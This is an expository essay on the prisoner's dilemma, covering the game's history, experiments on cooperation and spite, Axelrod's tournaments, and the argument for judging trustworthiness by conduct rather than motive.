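# The Prisoner's Dilemma and Cooperation as a Basis for Defining Who Counts as Trustworthy

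## The prisoner's dilemma and the proposal to judge people by cooperation

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by acting at the other's expense, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Since 1950, economists, biologists and philosophers have used the game to study how self-interested people can come to cooperate and why they often fail to.

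The game is also the basis for a proposal that a society should decide whom to trust by looking at people's conduct rather than their motives, which people often look to instead. Under this proposal, those who cooperate with cooperators count as trustworthy, and society should not wait for proof of malice before guarding against those who don't.

### A single play

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two bank robbers held in separate cells. A prosecutor offers both the same terms. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both keep silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each must choose before learning what the other has done.

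Keeping silent is the cooperative move, because it helps the other robber whatever he does. Confessing is defection: it gains something for the one who confesses, at the other's expense. In points, where more is better, the game looks like this, with the first player's payoff first in each cell:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
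| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have traditional letters. T, the temptation, is what a player gets for defecting on a cooperator (5). R, the reward, is what each gets when both cooperate (3), and P, the punishment, is what each gets when both defect (1). S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets for cooperating with a defector (0). Any numbers in the order T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. In *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000) explains that for repeated play, theorists usually also require R to be larger than the average of S and T. Otherwise two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. Here the average is 2.5, less than the 3 each player gets per round from steady cooperation.

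If the second player cooperates, the first player gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the second player defects, the first gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The first player therefore does better by defecting whatever the second does, so game theorists call defection the dominant move. She can work this out from her own payoffs, without guessing what the other player will do or knowing what the other player wants. The second player faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

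Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. If both players defect, one who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can move from 3 to 5 by defecting. Nor is an outcome where only one player defects, because the other can move from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each, to the equilibrium, which gives them 1 each.

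The dilemma does not require selfish players, because the points stand for whatever each player is trying to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people with any goals can do worse by each pursuing them rationally. Two parents who each want the best school place for their own child can end up with 1 point each, just as two thieves can.

### The experiment, the story and a comment by Nash

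The game began as an experiment in January 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row for pennies. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, reports that a hundred rounds of mutual defection would have earned one player nothing and the other 50 cents, while a hundred rounds of mutual cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They earned 40 cents and 65 cents, far from the equilibrium of mutual defection but also well short of full cooperation. Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the general idea that people settle on Nash equilibria.

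John Nash, for whom the equilibrium is named, disagreed, and Flood printed his comment in the report. Nash argued that the two men had played one long game rather than a hundred separate ones, since each could react to what the other had done. A strategy in such a game is a complete plan that includes those reactions. He granted that constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium over a hundred rounds. But he described another plan, which was to cooperate until the other player defects and then always defect. Two players following it would be very close to equilibrium, and exactly at one if the game had no fixed end. As a control, he suggested rotating the partners and telling nobody what the others had chosen until all the trials were over. This would remove the interaction, and he expected quite different results.

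Later that year, the mathematician Albert Tucker made up the story of the two prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. The economist Eric Rasmusen (2005) dates Tucker's unpublished handout, "A Two-Person Dilemma", to May 1950. Tucker usually gets credit for the name as well, but the earliest known use of "prisoner's dilemma" in print is in a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa.

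### Moving in turn: who trusts, and who is trustworthy

Two centuries before Rand, David Hume, in *Of the obligation of promises*, described a version in which the players move one after the other. Two neighbours grow corn. One man's crop is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow, and both would profit if each helped with the other's harvest. But neither cares about the other. The man who would have to help first doesn't expect the favour to be returned, so he doesn't help, and his neighbour doesn't help him either. Both lose their harvests, in Hume's words, "for want of mutual confidence and security".

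With the same payoffs, letting the second farmer see the first farmer's move does not change the result. If the first farmer has helped her, she gets 3 by helping him in return and 5 by staying at home. If he has not, she gets 0 by helping him and 1 by staying at home. She stays at home either way. The first farmer can work this out, so he chooses between 0 for helping and 1 for not helping, and he does not help.

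It does separate two things that the simultaneous game combines. The farmer who helps first is trusting his neighbour, because her choice decides whether he ends with 3 or with 0. She runs no such risk, because by the time she moves she already has the benefit of his work. If she helps him, she gives up the 2 extra points she could have had by staying at home, and he gets 3 instead of nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "trusting" for the first mover's cooperation and suggests that the second mover's cooperation shows her to be worthy of that trust. In the original game, where both move at once, each player has to be both trusting and trustworthy. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, who uses the same four numbers in *AI and Society*, points out that to reach 3 and 3, each player must accept being vulnerable to the other and must be someone who will not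 take advantage.

The second farmer's choice is evidence of whether he is trustworthy only if the first farmer has helped him. If the first farmer had stayed at home, the second would have done the same whether he was fair-minded or greedy, so an observer could not have told which he was.

The trust game, also known as the investment game, turns the farmers' problem into an experiment. It goes back to *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). The first player receives some money and may send any part of it to an anonymous second player. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, and the second player then returns any amount he likes. In an all-or-nothing version, the first player sends all her money or none, and the second player either keeps the whole tripled sum or returns two thirds of it, so a sender either doubles her money or loses it. The amount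 she sends measures her trust, and the share he returns measures his trustworthiness. Berg and her colleagues designed the experiment to exclude contracts, threats of punishment and concern for reputation in later rounds, and people still reciprocated.

### Playing more than once

When the game is played only once, neither player can respond to a defection. In a repeated game, the same two players remember the earlier rounds, so each can reward or punish the other's previous move. Each player chooses a strategy, a rule that specifies a move for every possible history of play.

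A few simple strategies come up constantly. Someone who plays always defect or always cooperate makes the same move in every round, whatever the other player does. Tit for tat means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Grim trigger, the plan in Nash's comment, means cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting for ever. A strategy is called nice if its player never defects first, so always cooperate, tit for tat and grim trigger are all nice. Tit for tat is the best known of these strategies, largely because it won two computer tournaments that Axelrod organised around 1980.

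Five rounds show how these strategies differ. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and score 15 each, while two players who always defect score 5 each. When tit for tat meets always defect, the tit-for-tat player loses the first round, defects from then on, and finishes with 4 points to the defector's 9. A player who always cooperates would score 0 to the defector's 25. Tit for tat and grim trigger differ only when the other player defects and then returns to cooperating. After a single defection, a tit-for-tat player defects once and then cooperates again, while a grim-trigger player never does. When two nice players meet, neither ever defects, so an onlooker cannot tell from their record alone which nice strategy either is following.

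The proposal centres on conditional cooperators, who cooperate with those who cooperate and withhold cooperation from those who do not. Tit for tat and grim trigger are both ways of doing this.

Repetition alone does not sustain cooperation, though, if the players know which round is the last. Suppose they know that they will play exactly ten rounds. A defection in round ten cannot be punished later, so both players defect, as they would in a single game. In round nine, both know that they will defect in round ten whatever they do now, so cooperating gains them nothing and they defect then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction because it starts at the end, applies to every earlier round. Two players who follow it defect ten times and score 10 each, whereas steady cooperation would have given them 30 each.

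The backward induction argument seems to prove too much. Some philosophers have argued that any known upper limit on the number of rounds is enough to make rational players defect from the start. That would include a shopkeeper and a customer, who know that they cannot possibly do business more than a trillion times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the argument assumes knowledge people do not have. For their dealings to count as a game of fixed length, the shopkeeper and the customer would both have to know in advance which sale will be their last. Backward induction also requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. If one player thinks there is some chance that the other plays tit for tat, both can have reason to cooperate until close to the end. People behave roughly this way. In long games with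 a fixed number of rounds, they play much as they do in games with no fixed end, except in the last few rounds.

The standard model of an open-ended game replaces the fixed number of rounds with a continuation probability, *w*, which is the chance after each round that the same two players will meet again. They can expect two rounds if *w* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9, but they never know that a round is the last, so backward induction cannot start. When *w* is close to zero, the game is nearly a single play and defection looks as good as it did in the table. As *w* rises, the 2 points a player gains by defecting on a cooperator matter less compared with the cooperation that may be lost in later rounds. People have used this to explain why villagers are more courteous than city dwellers, and why diners tip better at restaurants near home.

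### The proposal as an argument

The full case for judging people by cooperation has four premises. It is a reconstruction based on ideas from Hume, the game theorists and the experimenters, who did not combine them into this argument themselves.

1. Many encounters in social life have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.
2. What other people gain or lose in such an encounter depends on the move someone makes, whatever the motive behind it.
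3. Conditional cooperation can sustain itself among people who look after their own interests.
4. People who have cooperated in the past tend to cooperate in the future.

Therefore a society should count conditional cooperators as trustworthy, and it should not make proof of malice the test for guarding against anyone else.

The claim about social life starts from ordinary exchange. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill owns a blue cap but prefers Rose's red one, and Rose prefers his. Each would most like to have both caps. If they must decide separately whether to hand over their caps, each does better by keeping their own, whatever the other does, yet both would rather swap than stay as they are. This has the same structure as the prisoners' problem. Much trade resembles the farmers' version even more closely, as when the buyer of a car has paid but the seller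 has not yet handed over the title. *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* (2007), a paper on trust experiments, makes the general point that in much of economic life the two sides fulfill their obligations at different times and enforcement is expensive, so one side has to trust and the other has to be trustworthy.

In the payoff table, a defector's motive makes no difference to the loss he causes. Someone who cooperates while her partner defects gets 0 instead of 3, whether he hated her or gave her no thought at all. Malice here means placing a negative value on another person's welfare, so an indifferent partner does the same harm without malice. Motive makes no difference to the benefit of cooperation either. Hume says that he learns to do a service to another "without bearing him any real kindness", because he foresees that the other will return it in the hope of more. A neighbour he helps with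 the harvest gets his corn in whether or not Hume feels kindly towards him.

It matters whether conditional cooperation can sustain itself, because a society that asked people to meet a standard, and let those who met it be ruined by those who did not, would soon run out of people who met it. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), by Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton, is the classic source for the claim that such cooperation can last. They concluded from a mathematical model and a computer tournament that cooperation based on reciprocity can start where nobody cooperates, do well among many other strategies, and resist newcomers once it is common.

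The last premise connects a person's record with what others may expect of him. On Hume's account, people already treat promises this way, because anyone who says "I promise" accepts the penalty of never being trusted again if he fails to perform. Kuipers likewise says that people judge a partner's trustworthiness by their own experience of him and by his reputation. Without some such link, a history of cooperation would not help the next person decide whether to move first.

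The conclusion concerns the second mover's trustworthiness, which a person can have without being trusting, and vice versa. Under the proposal, a community can stop cooperating with someone before it has established that he meant harm. Guarding against him may only require withholding the next act of cooperation, as a tit-for-tat player would. If a farmer brings in his neighbour's corn and she then stays at home while his rots, he can decline to help her next year without first finding out whether she bears him a grudge. Motives can still matter under the proposal, since a court or a friend may have good reason to ask about them. Some philosophers also hold that a trustworthy person must have the right motives as well as the right record.

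## Defection and malice

A defector does the same damage whatever his motive. This gives a society a reason to stop looking for malice only if many defectors have none, because if nearly all of them were malicious, a test for malice would identify mostly the same people as a test for defection.

### Four reasons to defect

People can defect out of greed, fear, error or malice. A greedy player expects her partner to cooperate and prefers the 5 points from defecting (T) to the 3 from cooperating (R). A frightened player expects her partner to defect and prefers 1 point (P) to 0 (S). Someone who defects in error has misread the payoff table, or meant to help with the harvest but came on the wrong day. A malicious player wants her partner to lose.

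When both players move at once, her partner cannot tell from a single move whether she defected out of fear, greed, error or malice. He can tell a little more when they move in turn. If he has already brought in her corn and she then stays at home, she cannot have been afraid that he would exploit her, so she was greedy, mistaken or malicious. Fear is therefore a poor excuse for not returning help, though it can excuse someone who does not help first.

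### How much goodwill cooperation takes

The absence of malice guarantees little, as a simple model shows. Suppose a player values her own points plus *a* times her partner's points. The points now stand for money or corn, and *a* measures how much she cares about him. If *a* is 1, she cares about him as much as about herself. If it is 0, she is indifferent to him, and if it is negative, she is malicious.

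Suppose first that he defects. If she cooperates, she gets 0 and he gets 5, which is worth 5*a* to her. If she defects, each gets 1, which is worth 1 + *a* to her. She cooperates only if 5*a* is at least 1 + *a*, so *a* must be at least 1/4.

If he cooperates and she does too, each gets 3, which is worth 3 + 3*a* to her. If he cooperates and she defects, she gets 5 and he gets nothing, which is worth 5 to her. She cooperates only if 3*a* is at least 2, so *a* must be at least 2/3. Cooperating with a cooperator takes more goodwill than cooperating with a defector because she gives up 2 points instead of 1, and he gains 3 instead of 4.

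| Her weight on his payoff | If he cooperates | If he defects |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 (malice) | She defects | She defects |
| 0 (indifference) | She defects | She defects |
| Between 0 and 1/4 | She defects | She defects |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | She defects | She cooperates |
| Above 2/3 | She cooperates | She cooperates |

In a single play, an indifferent player makes the same move as one who hates her partner, and so does a player with a little goodwill, say an *a* of 0.2. Ruling out malice is therefore not enough to show that someone will return cooperation. A society that guarded only against malice would leave its cooperators exposed to defection by everyone whose weight lies between 0 and 2/3.

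The table has no row for the conditional cooperator, who cooperates with cooperators and not with defectors. With these payoffs, no fixed weight produces that behaviour in a single play. A player with a weight of 1/2 does the reverse, defecting against cooperators and cooperating with defectors. A conditional cooperator's goodwill would have to depend on how the other person behaves, with a weight of at least 2/3 for cooperators and less than 1/4 for defectors. Repeating the game changes this, because even a mildly spiteful player can then gain by cooperating.

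### Greed and fear in the laboratory

Many people cooperate in one-shot games, and economists have tried to work out why the rest don't. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, pooled 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. She measured fear by the fraction of P that a player loses by cooperating with a defector, (P − S)/P, and greed by the fraction of T that a player passes up by cooperating with a cooperator, (T − R)/T. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, fear is 1 and greed is 0.4. Fear best explained why people cooperated more in some one-shot games than in others, while greed was the better explanation when the same players met for a fixed number of rounds.

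Mengel concluded on an LSE blog that people who fail to cooperate mostly do so because they fear being exploited, not because they are greedy. Her example is the game show *Golden Balls*, in which two finalists separately choose to split or steal a jackpot. If only one steals, the stealer takes everything, and if both steal, both get nothing. A finalist whose opponent steals gets nothing either way, so splitting carries no risk, and finalists split surprisingly often.

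*Golden Balls* is not quite a prisoner's dilemma, though, because P and S are both zero, and some of the games in Mengel's data had the same feature. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) repeated her analysis of 73 games that people had played once or with randomly changing partners. They then kept only the 36 games that met both conditions for a standard dilemma, T > R > P > S and an R larger than the average of T and S. The estimated effect of fear fell to less than a fifth of its original size and was no longer statistically significant, but a real effect would also have been harder to detect with half as many games.

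Gächter and colleagues therefore designed eight games in which greed, fear and the gain from mutual cooperation were each high or low, in every combination. They recruited 322 students and online workers to play all eight without learning any results in between, though 42 of them dropped out. The students cooperated between 28% and 49% of the time, depending on the game, and the online workers between 40% and 60%. People cooperated less when greed was high and more when mutual cooperation offered a large gain over mutual defection. Raising fear, the possible loss from trusting a defector, had no clear effect. Then 1,609 other people each played one of the eight games, and between 47% and 64% of them cooperated. In this group, only the gain from mutual cooperation had a clear effect.

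These results weaken the claim that most one-shot defectors are merely frightened, but they do not rule fear out. A player's fear depends on how likely she thinks exploitation is, as well as on how much she would lose by it. Gächter and colleagues asked participants how likely their partner was to cooperate, and those who expected cooperation were more likely to cooperate themselves, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.48. Some of them may have assumed that others were like themselves. But in related experiments, changing people's expectations also changed how much they cooperated.

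About two thirds of the people who played all eight games cooperated in some and defected in others. The weighted-payoff model suggests why. In one of the games, a weight of about 0.2 is enough to make someone cooperate with a cooperator, while in another it takes more than 0.9. Someone whose weight stays the same can therefore cooperate in the first game and defect in the second, so a single defection may reflect the payoffs as much as the person.

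### Paying to hurt someone

A player in a prisoner's dilemma gains by defecting, so defection is weak evidence of malice. To measure malice directly, experimenters remove the gain and see who still harms the other player.

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, put 116 people, mostly students, into anonymous groups of four. The players first won money by betting. The two whose surnames came first in the alphabet could bet more than the others and also received a gift, which everyone knew about. On average, the favoured players ended up with about £11 and the others with about £6. Each player could then destroy, or "burn", the others' money at a price of 2 to 25 pence per pound. Nobody could gain anything by burning, yet 62.5% did it, and players lost an average of 48.7% of their earnings. Burning fell noticeably only at the highest price.

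The burning doesn't show that most people are malicious. Players who burned others' money mostly targeted the richest players, and the disadvantaged burners cared whether a rich player had won his money or received it as a gift. Zizzo and Oswald attribute this to envy or a concern for fairness. They also think that the favoured players burned partly because they expected the others to burn their money.

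In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) gave both players the same opportunities so that unfairness would not be a motive. Forty students in fixed pairs earned money by filling in questionnaires about magazine advertisements. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's earnings, at no cost and for no benefit. When victims could see what had happened, students destroyed money in 8.5% of their decisions. The rate was 39.4% in a second version, where chance also destroyed some of the money, so victims usually could not tell whether their partners had done anything.

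Abbink and Sadrieh attributed the difference to a pleasure in being nasty that people indulge when they need not fear retaliation. But they allowed that students may instead have destroyed money because they expected their partners to do the same, which would be closer to fear than to malice. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) removed the later rounds and made destruction costly. People still destroyed more when chance might have destroyed the money anyway, at a rate of 25%, compared with 10% when they had to act openly.

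The clearest attempt to separate the motives is *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, by Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025). They had 300 students make three kinds of decision about whether to burn, or destroy, another person's money. Burning was always free, so even slight spite could be enough to prompt it. In the ordinary game, two players each had 60 Czech crowns and chose at the same time whether to burn 30 of the other's. In another part, each student said whether she would burn if her partner had burned, and whether she would if he had not. In the remaining part, a student with 30 crowns could burn half of the 60 crowns held by someone who could not act.

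A spiteful student would burn every time. A student who disliked inequality would copy an active partner's choice but also burn the money of the richer, inactive one. A reciprocal student would copy the active partner and leave the inactive one alone. Of the 300 students, 45% were reciprocal, 45.3% never burned, 6% acted from dislike of inequality and 1.7%, or five people, were spiteful. Even among the 8.6% who burned in the ordinary game, reciprocal students outnumbered spiteful ones three to one. Staněk and colleagues also did not find that students burned more when they could hide it, although the sample gave them a 93% chance of detecting a difference as big as the one Abbink and Herrmann reported.

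These were students at one Czech university, and other groups may be nastier. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that in about 30% of cases, people reduced someone else's income without gaining financially themselves. The rate was 60% in games built around feuds and 14% in social dilemmas where players could punish each other and retaliate. It was also higher in field experiments than in laboratories. But the 30% includes acts of envy and revenge as well as spite, so malice can account for only part of it.

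In the main experiments by Gächter and colleagues, between 36% and 72% of players defected, depending on the game and the group. Staněk and colleagues classed 1.7% of their participants as spiteful. The comparison is rough because the people and the games were different, but the gap is so wide that malice probably explains only a small share of ordinary defection. A society that waited for proof of malice would miss most of the people who defect on cooperators.

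Karakostas and colleagues also found that people destroy less when others can observe them. This makes malice hard to prove, since malicious people may hide it. It also poses a problem for the proposal, because a society that judges people by their conduct must be able to observe it.

### Exploiting people without meaning to

Outside the laboratory, people can also exploit others without admitting it to themselves. A club treasurer, for example, might keep borrowing from the club's funds, each time with a reason and an intention to pay the money back. He may have no plan to rob the members, only a series of excuses that he half believes. His sincerity makes him harder to catch, because people are fairly good at spotting a deliberate cheat. Safeguards aimed only at deliberate thieves will not stop him.

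Hoffman (2017), in *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling*, makes a similar argument about honesty. A company might test many versions of an advertisement and keep whichever attracts the most customers, without asking why it works. This process doesn't favour true claims over false ones, and most possible claims are false, so the company ends up saying false things even though nobody there decides to mislead anyone. Hoffman infers that an observer can judge such a strategy from what the company does in public, without knowing what anyone there feels. He treats honest intent as something that needs its own evidence. He thinks people who defend themselves only when the evidence of bad intent is unambiguous should expect more of the behaviour they failed to stop.

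He was replying to Nate Soares, who had argued that expecting good intentions from others is a valuable public good. Soares wrote that in small, high-trust communities, almost everyone is almost always trying to do good by their own lights, and that casting doubt on this is nearly always a bad idea. Soares accepted that well-meaning people often do harm, but he thought eroding trust in someone's aims was much worse than eroding trust in their judgment.

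Soares's worry applies more to Hoffman's choice of words than to the practice of judging by conduct. Hoffman redefines "bad intent" so that it requires no conscious ill will, but most readers will still hear an accusation. One commenter objected that accusations of bad faith are common and attractive because people can make them on thin evidence, and asked whether Hoffman had met his own standard of evidence. Hoffman admitted he had not. The club's members can avoid this trouble by saying only that the treasurer has taken money five times and that someone else should hold the keys, leaving open whether he meant to rob them.

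### What motives are good for

The best reason to care about motives is that they help show which response will work. Suppose a village wants the farmer who stayed at home to help next time. If she got the day wrong, someone only has to tell her the right day. If she was willing to help but afraid to go first, the village could promise to cover her loss if her neighbour doesn't return the help. If she was greedy, the village could fine her.

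The fine needed to make a player cooperate depends on how she feels about her neighbour. An indifferent player gains 2 points by defecting on a cooperator and 1 by defecting on a defector, so any fine above 2 points is enough. If she is malicious, with an *a* of −1, each point he loses is worth as much to her as a point of her own. Against a cooperator, defecting is then worth 5 to her and cooperating is worth 3 − 3 = 0. Against a defector, defecting is worth 1 − 1 = 0 and cooperating is worth −5. She prefers defection by 5 points in both cases, so a fine of 3 points would make an indifferent player cooperate but would not change her choice.

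Motives matter for other reasons too. If a well-meaning person went wrong step by step, others can learn how to avoid doing the same. A village that shunned people for every honest mistake would soon shun almost everyone, and courts often consider intent before punishing someone.

A neighbour who has stopped helping her can still investigate her motive by telling her how her absence harmed him and seeing what she does next. Someone who made a mistake will probably correct it. If she apologises but stays home for the next two harvests, her explanations matter less each time. Her motive is still worth investigating because the village has to choose a remedy, but precautions can come first.

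### Hanlon's razor

People also judge motives badly. In *The 'Worst Motive' Fallacy*, Walmsley and O'Madagain gave 323 people short stories about someone with a good and a bad reason for the same act. In one, a politician wants to hire a computer engineer both because he needs the work and because he could send her opponent's supporters misleading messages about the date of the vote. The engineer refuses to send the messages, so she must either employ him for ordinary maintenance or hire a hacker to mislead the voters. When participants rated a motive as worse, they were more likely to expect the character to act on it. But they tended to choose the better option when asked what they would do themselves.

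Walmsley and O'Madagain conclude that any moral theory that tells people to judge actions by their motives should come with a warning. Their evidence is modest. The result was only just statistically significant, and the participants' guess was not necessarily wrong, since nobody knows what the imaginary politician would have done. It may be reasonable to expect the worst of someone who has already planned to cheat voters.

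Ballantyne and Ditto (2021), in *Hanlon's Razor*, review studies in which people attribute self-interest to their political opponents, especially when they care strongly about the issue, and believe that their own side acts from love and the other side from hate. Hanlon's razor is the maxim "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity". Ballantyne and Ditto take "stupidity" to cover every intellectual failing, including bad information and lapses of attention, and "malice" to cover every moral failing, including selfishness and lack of empathy. In this broad sense, even the indifferent player in the prisoner's dilemma is malicious, although she wishes nobody harm.

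Ballantyne and Ditto consider two defences of the maxim. One is that it makes people's judgments more accurate by correcting their tendency to see malice everywhere. But some people do act from bad motives, and others are both wicked and foolish, so the correction will sometimes make judgments less accurate. The other defence is that the maxim makes people more charitable and so helps them get along, whether or not they are right about each other. They think this may sometimes work, but point out that calling an opponent stupid can also make a quarrel worse.

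Joe Biden once told a story that supports being charitable about other people's motives. As a young senator, he was disgusted when Jesse Helms opposed a bill to help disabled people, and he complained that Helms did not care about them. Another senator, Mike Mansfield, told him that Helms and his wife had adopted a disabled boy after reading about him in a newspaper. Mansfield advised Biden to question a man's judgment but never his motives. Biden had been wrong to think Helms did not care about disabled people, but he did not have to change his mind about the bill or about how Helms was likely to vote on the next one.

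People can take advantage of so much charity. Ballantyne and Ditto describe a cynical counterpart to the razor, which is never to admit to malice when stupidity will do. Someone who knows that others will forgive incompetence can pretend to be incompetent. The razor reduces the number of people wrongly accused of malice, but it also lets more malicious people pass as incompetent, and it doesn't help anyone tell malice from incompetence. A more suspicious rule protects people from exploitation, but they lose the cooperation of others who meant well.

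The proposal to judge people by whether they cooperate avoids part of this dilemma. If a neighbour withholds his help from anyone who failed to return it, an exploiter gains nothing by pretending to be a fool, because fools lose the neighbour's help too. The neighbour also doesn't have to call anyone wicked based on a guess. However, people who defected by honest mistake lose the next act of cooperation along with the exploiters.

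## Reciprocity: when tit for tat is the best reply to itself

A farmer who stops helping a neighbour after she fails to help him, and starts again once she helps him again, is playing tit for tat. The case for judging people by cooperation assumes that self-interested people can keep up this policy. Two computer tournaments persuaded many readers that they can. A short calculation gives better support, because it shows how likely another meeting must be for tit for tat to be the best reply to itself, and it doesn't depend on which programs entered a tournament.

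### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979, Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs that would play it repeatedly. Each of the 14 programs played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The payoffs in each round were 5, 3, 1 and 0, so two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each, and two that always defected would score 200. The program with the highest total score won.

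Tit for tat was the simplest of the fourteen programs, and it came first with an average of 504 points per match. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) points out that tit for tat won, oddly, without outscoring its opponent in a single match. It can draw level but never overtake, because it defects on a cooperating opponent only after that opponent has defected on it. In its worst match it scored 225 points to its opponent's 230. Another program outscored twelve of its opponents but came eleventh, because most of those matches produced few points for either side.

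The top eight programs were all nice. They earned close to 600 points whenever they played each other, and no other group of programs did as well.

Axelrod then held a second tournament and sent the entrants an analysis of the first to use in designing their programs. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that there were 62 entrants, and the random program brought the field to 63. This time the entrants did not know how long the matches would last, so they could not plan to defect in the final round. Anatol Rapoport (not the Rapoport who later reanalysed the scores) entered tit for tat, and it won again.

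Axelrod credited tit for tat's success to five traits. It is nice, meaning it never defects first, and provocable, meaning it answers a defection at once. It is forgiving, because it returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does. It is not envious, because it does not try to outscore its opponent. It is also clear, so other players can work out what it is doing and see that they do better by cooperating with it.

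The least obvious of these traits is the lack of envy. Someone who cares only about the gap between her score and her partner's subtracts his points from her own, which gives his welfare a weight of −1. She would consider 3 points each no better than 1 point each. A player who wants to do well for herself has no reason to mind her partner doing well too.

### How much the other entrants mattered

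Tit for tat's two victories became famous, but for decades nobody could check them properly. The code for the first tournament is lost. The entrants' programs for the second survive in Fortran, but the code that ran the final tournament does not. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got all 63 strategies working again with minimal changes. They also had to work out the length of one match, because Axelrod had used five fixed lengths for every pair of programs but listed only four. The missing one had to be 156 rounds to give the average he reported.

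Some programs make random choices, so the tournament's result depends partly on luck. Knight and colleagues therefore ran it 25,000 times. Tit for tat came first in about 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in 1980, won another 31%. It behaves much like tit for tat, but it can break out of a run of mutual defection, and it stops cooperating with opponents that seem to defect constantly or move at random.

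Most of the other rankings changed little. The main exception near the top was a program by Danny Champion, which fell from second place to twelfth. Knight and colleagues found and corrected an error in its code, but it is unclear whether the error affected the original result.

They also found that the field had been especially favourable to tit for tat. The programs cooperated in 75% of their moves on average. Many entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament and had written programs that resembled it or cooperated with it. But tit for tat still won in about 85% of cases when Knight and colleagues added one strategy from a collection of 209 others, and in about 75% when they added four.

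Adding the whole collection did change the result. The best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, came sixteenth out of 272, so tit for tat finished lower still. Optimisation algorithms had trained most of the leading strategies. These strategies cooperated strongly with each other but seem to have gained some of their advantage by exploiting weaker opponents. Tit for tat never exploits anyone who has cooperated throughout, so it misses out on points in a field with many exploitable players.

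An earlier rerun had a similar result. In 2004 and 2005, researchers marked the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book with several new tournaments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tit for tat came fourteenth of fifty in the one most like his. The winner, Adaptive Pavlov, played tit for tat for six rounds, used the replies to classify its opponent as one of several well-known strategies, and then switched to the best response. Nice strategies all respond the same way to six rounds of tit for tat, so Adaptive Pavlov could not identify and exploit unconditional cooperators. It won because its designer had correctly guessed that the tournament would include few of them.

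The tournament's format also affects which program wins. Rapoport and colleagues took the scores from the first tournament and divided the fifteen programs, including the random one, into three groups of five, with the winner of each group going on to a final. They tried all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit for tat won only 11% of these tournaments, while the program that had originally come second won 30%. When the eight nice programs played only each other, tit for tat tied for last place. Much of its original lead had come from scoring better than its closest rivals against two programs that were not nice.

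Nice programs, which never defect first, still won 99.7% of the regrouped tournaments. The first tournament is therefore better evidence for not defecting first than for tit for tat. That is enough to support the proposal to judge people by cooperation, which requires that conditional cooperators have no good reason to stop cooperating with each other, even if they don't finish ahead of everyone else.

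### The best reply to tit for tat

Suppose a player knows that her partner plays tit for tat. His next move will copy her last one, so she only ever faces two situations, one in which he is about to cooperate and one in which he is about to defect. The chance of another round, *w*, does not change, so her prospects are the same each time he is about to cooperate. If defecting is her best move in that situation once, it is her best move there every time.

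This leaves her with three plans to compare. She can always cooperate, always defect, or alternate, defecting when he is about to cooperate and cooperating when he is about to defect. When she alternates, she exploits him, accepts one round of punishment to win back his cooperation, and then exploits him again.

To compare the plans, she adds up the points she expects from each. The present round is certain, the next happens with probability *w*, the one after that with probability *w*², and so on. The expected number of rounds is therefore 1 + *w* + *w*² + … = 1/(1 − *w*).

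If she always cooperates, she gets R in every round, for a total of R/(1 − *w*). If she always defects, she gets T once and then P in every later round, for a total of T + *w*P/(1 − *w*). If she alternates, starting with defection, she gets T and S alternately. Each pair of rounds is worth T + *w*S, and the next pair starts with probability *w*², so her total is (T + *w*S)/(1 − *w*²).

| Her plan against tit for tat | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.6 | *w* = 2/3 | *w* = 0.9 |
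|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 6 | 7.5 | 9 | 30 |
| Always defect | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 14 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 6.7 | 7.8 | 9 | 26.3 |

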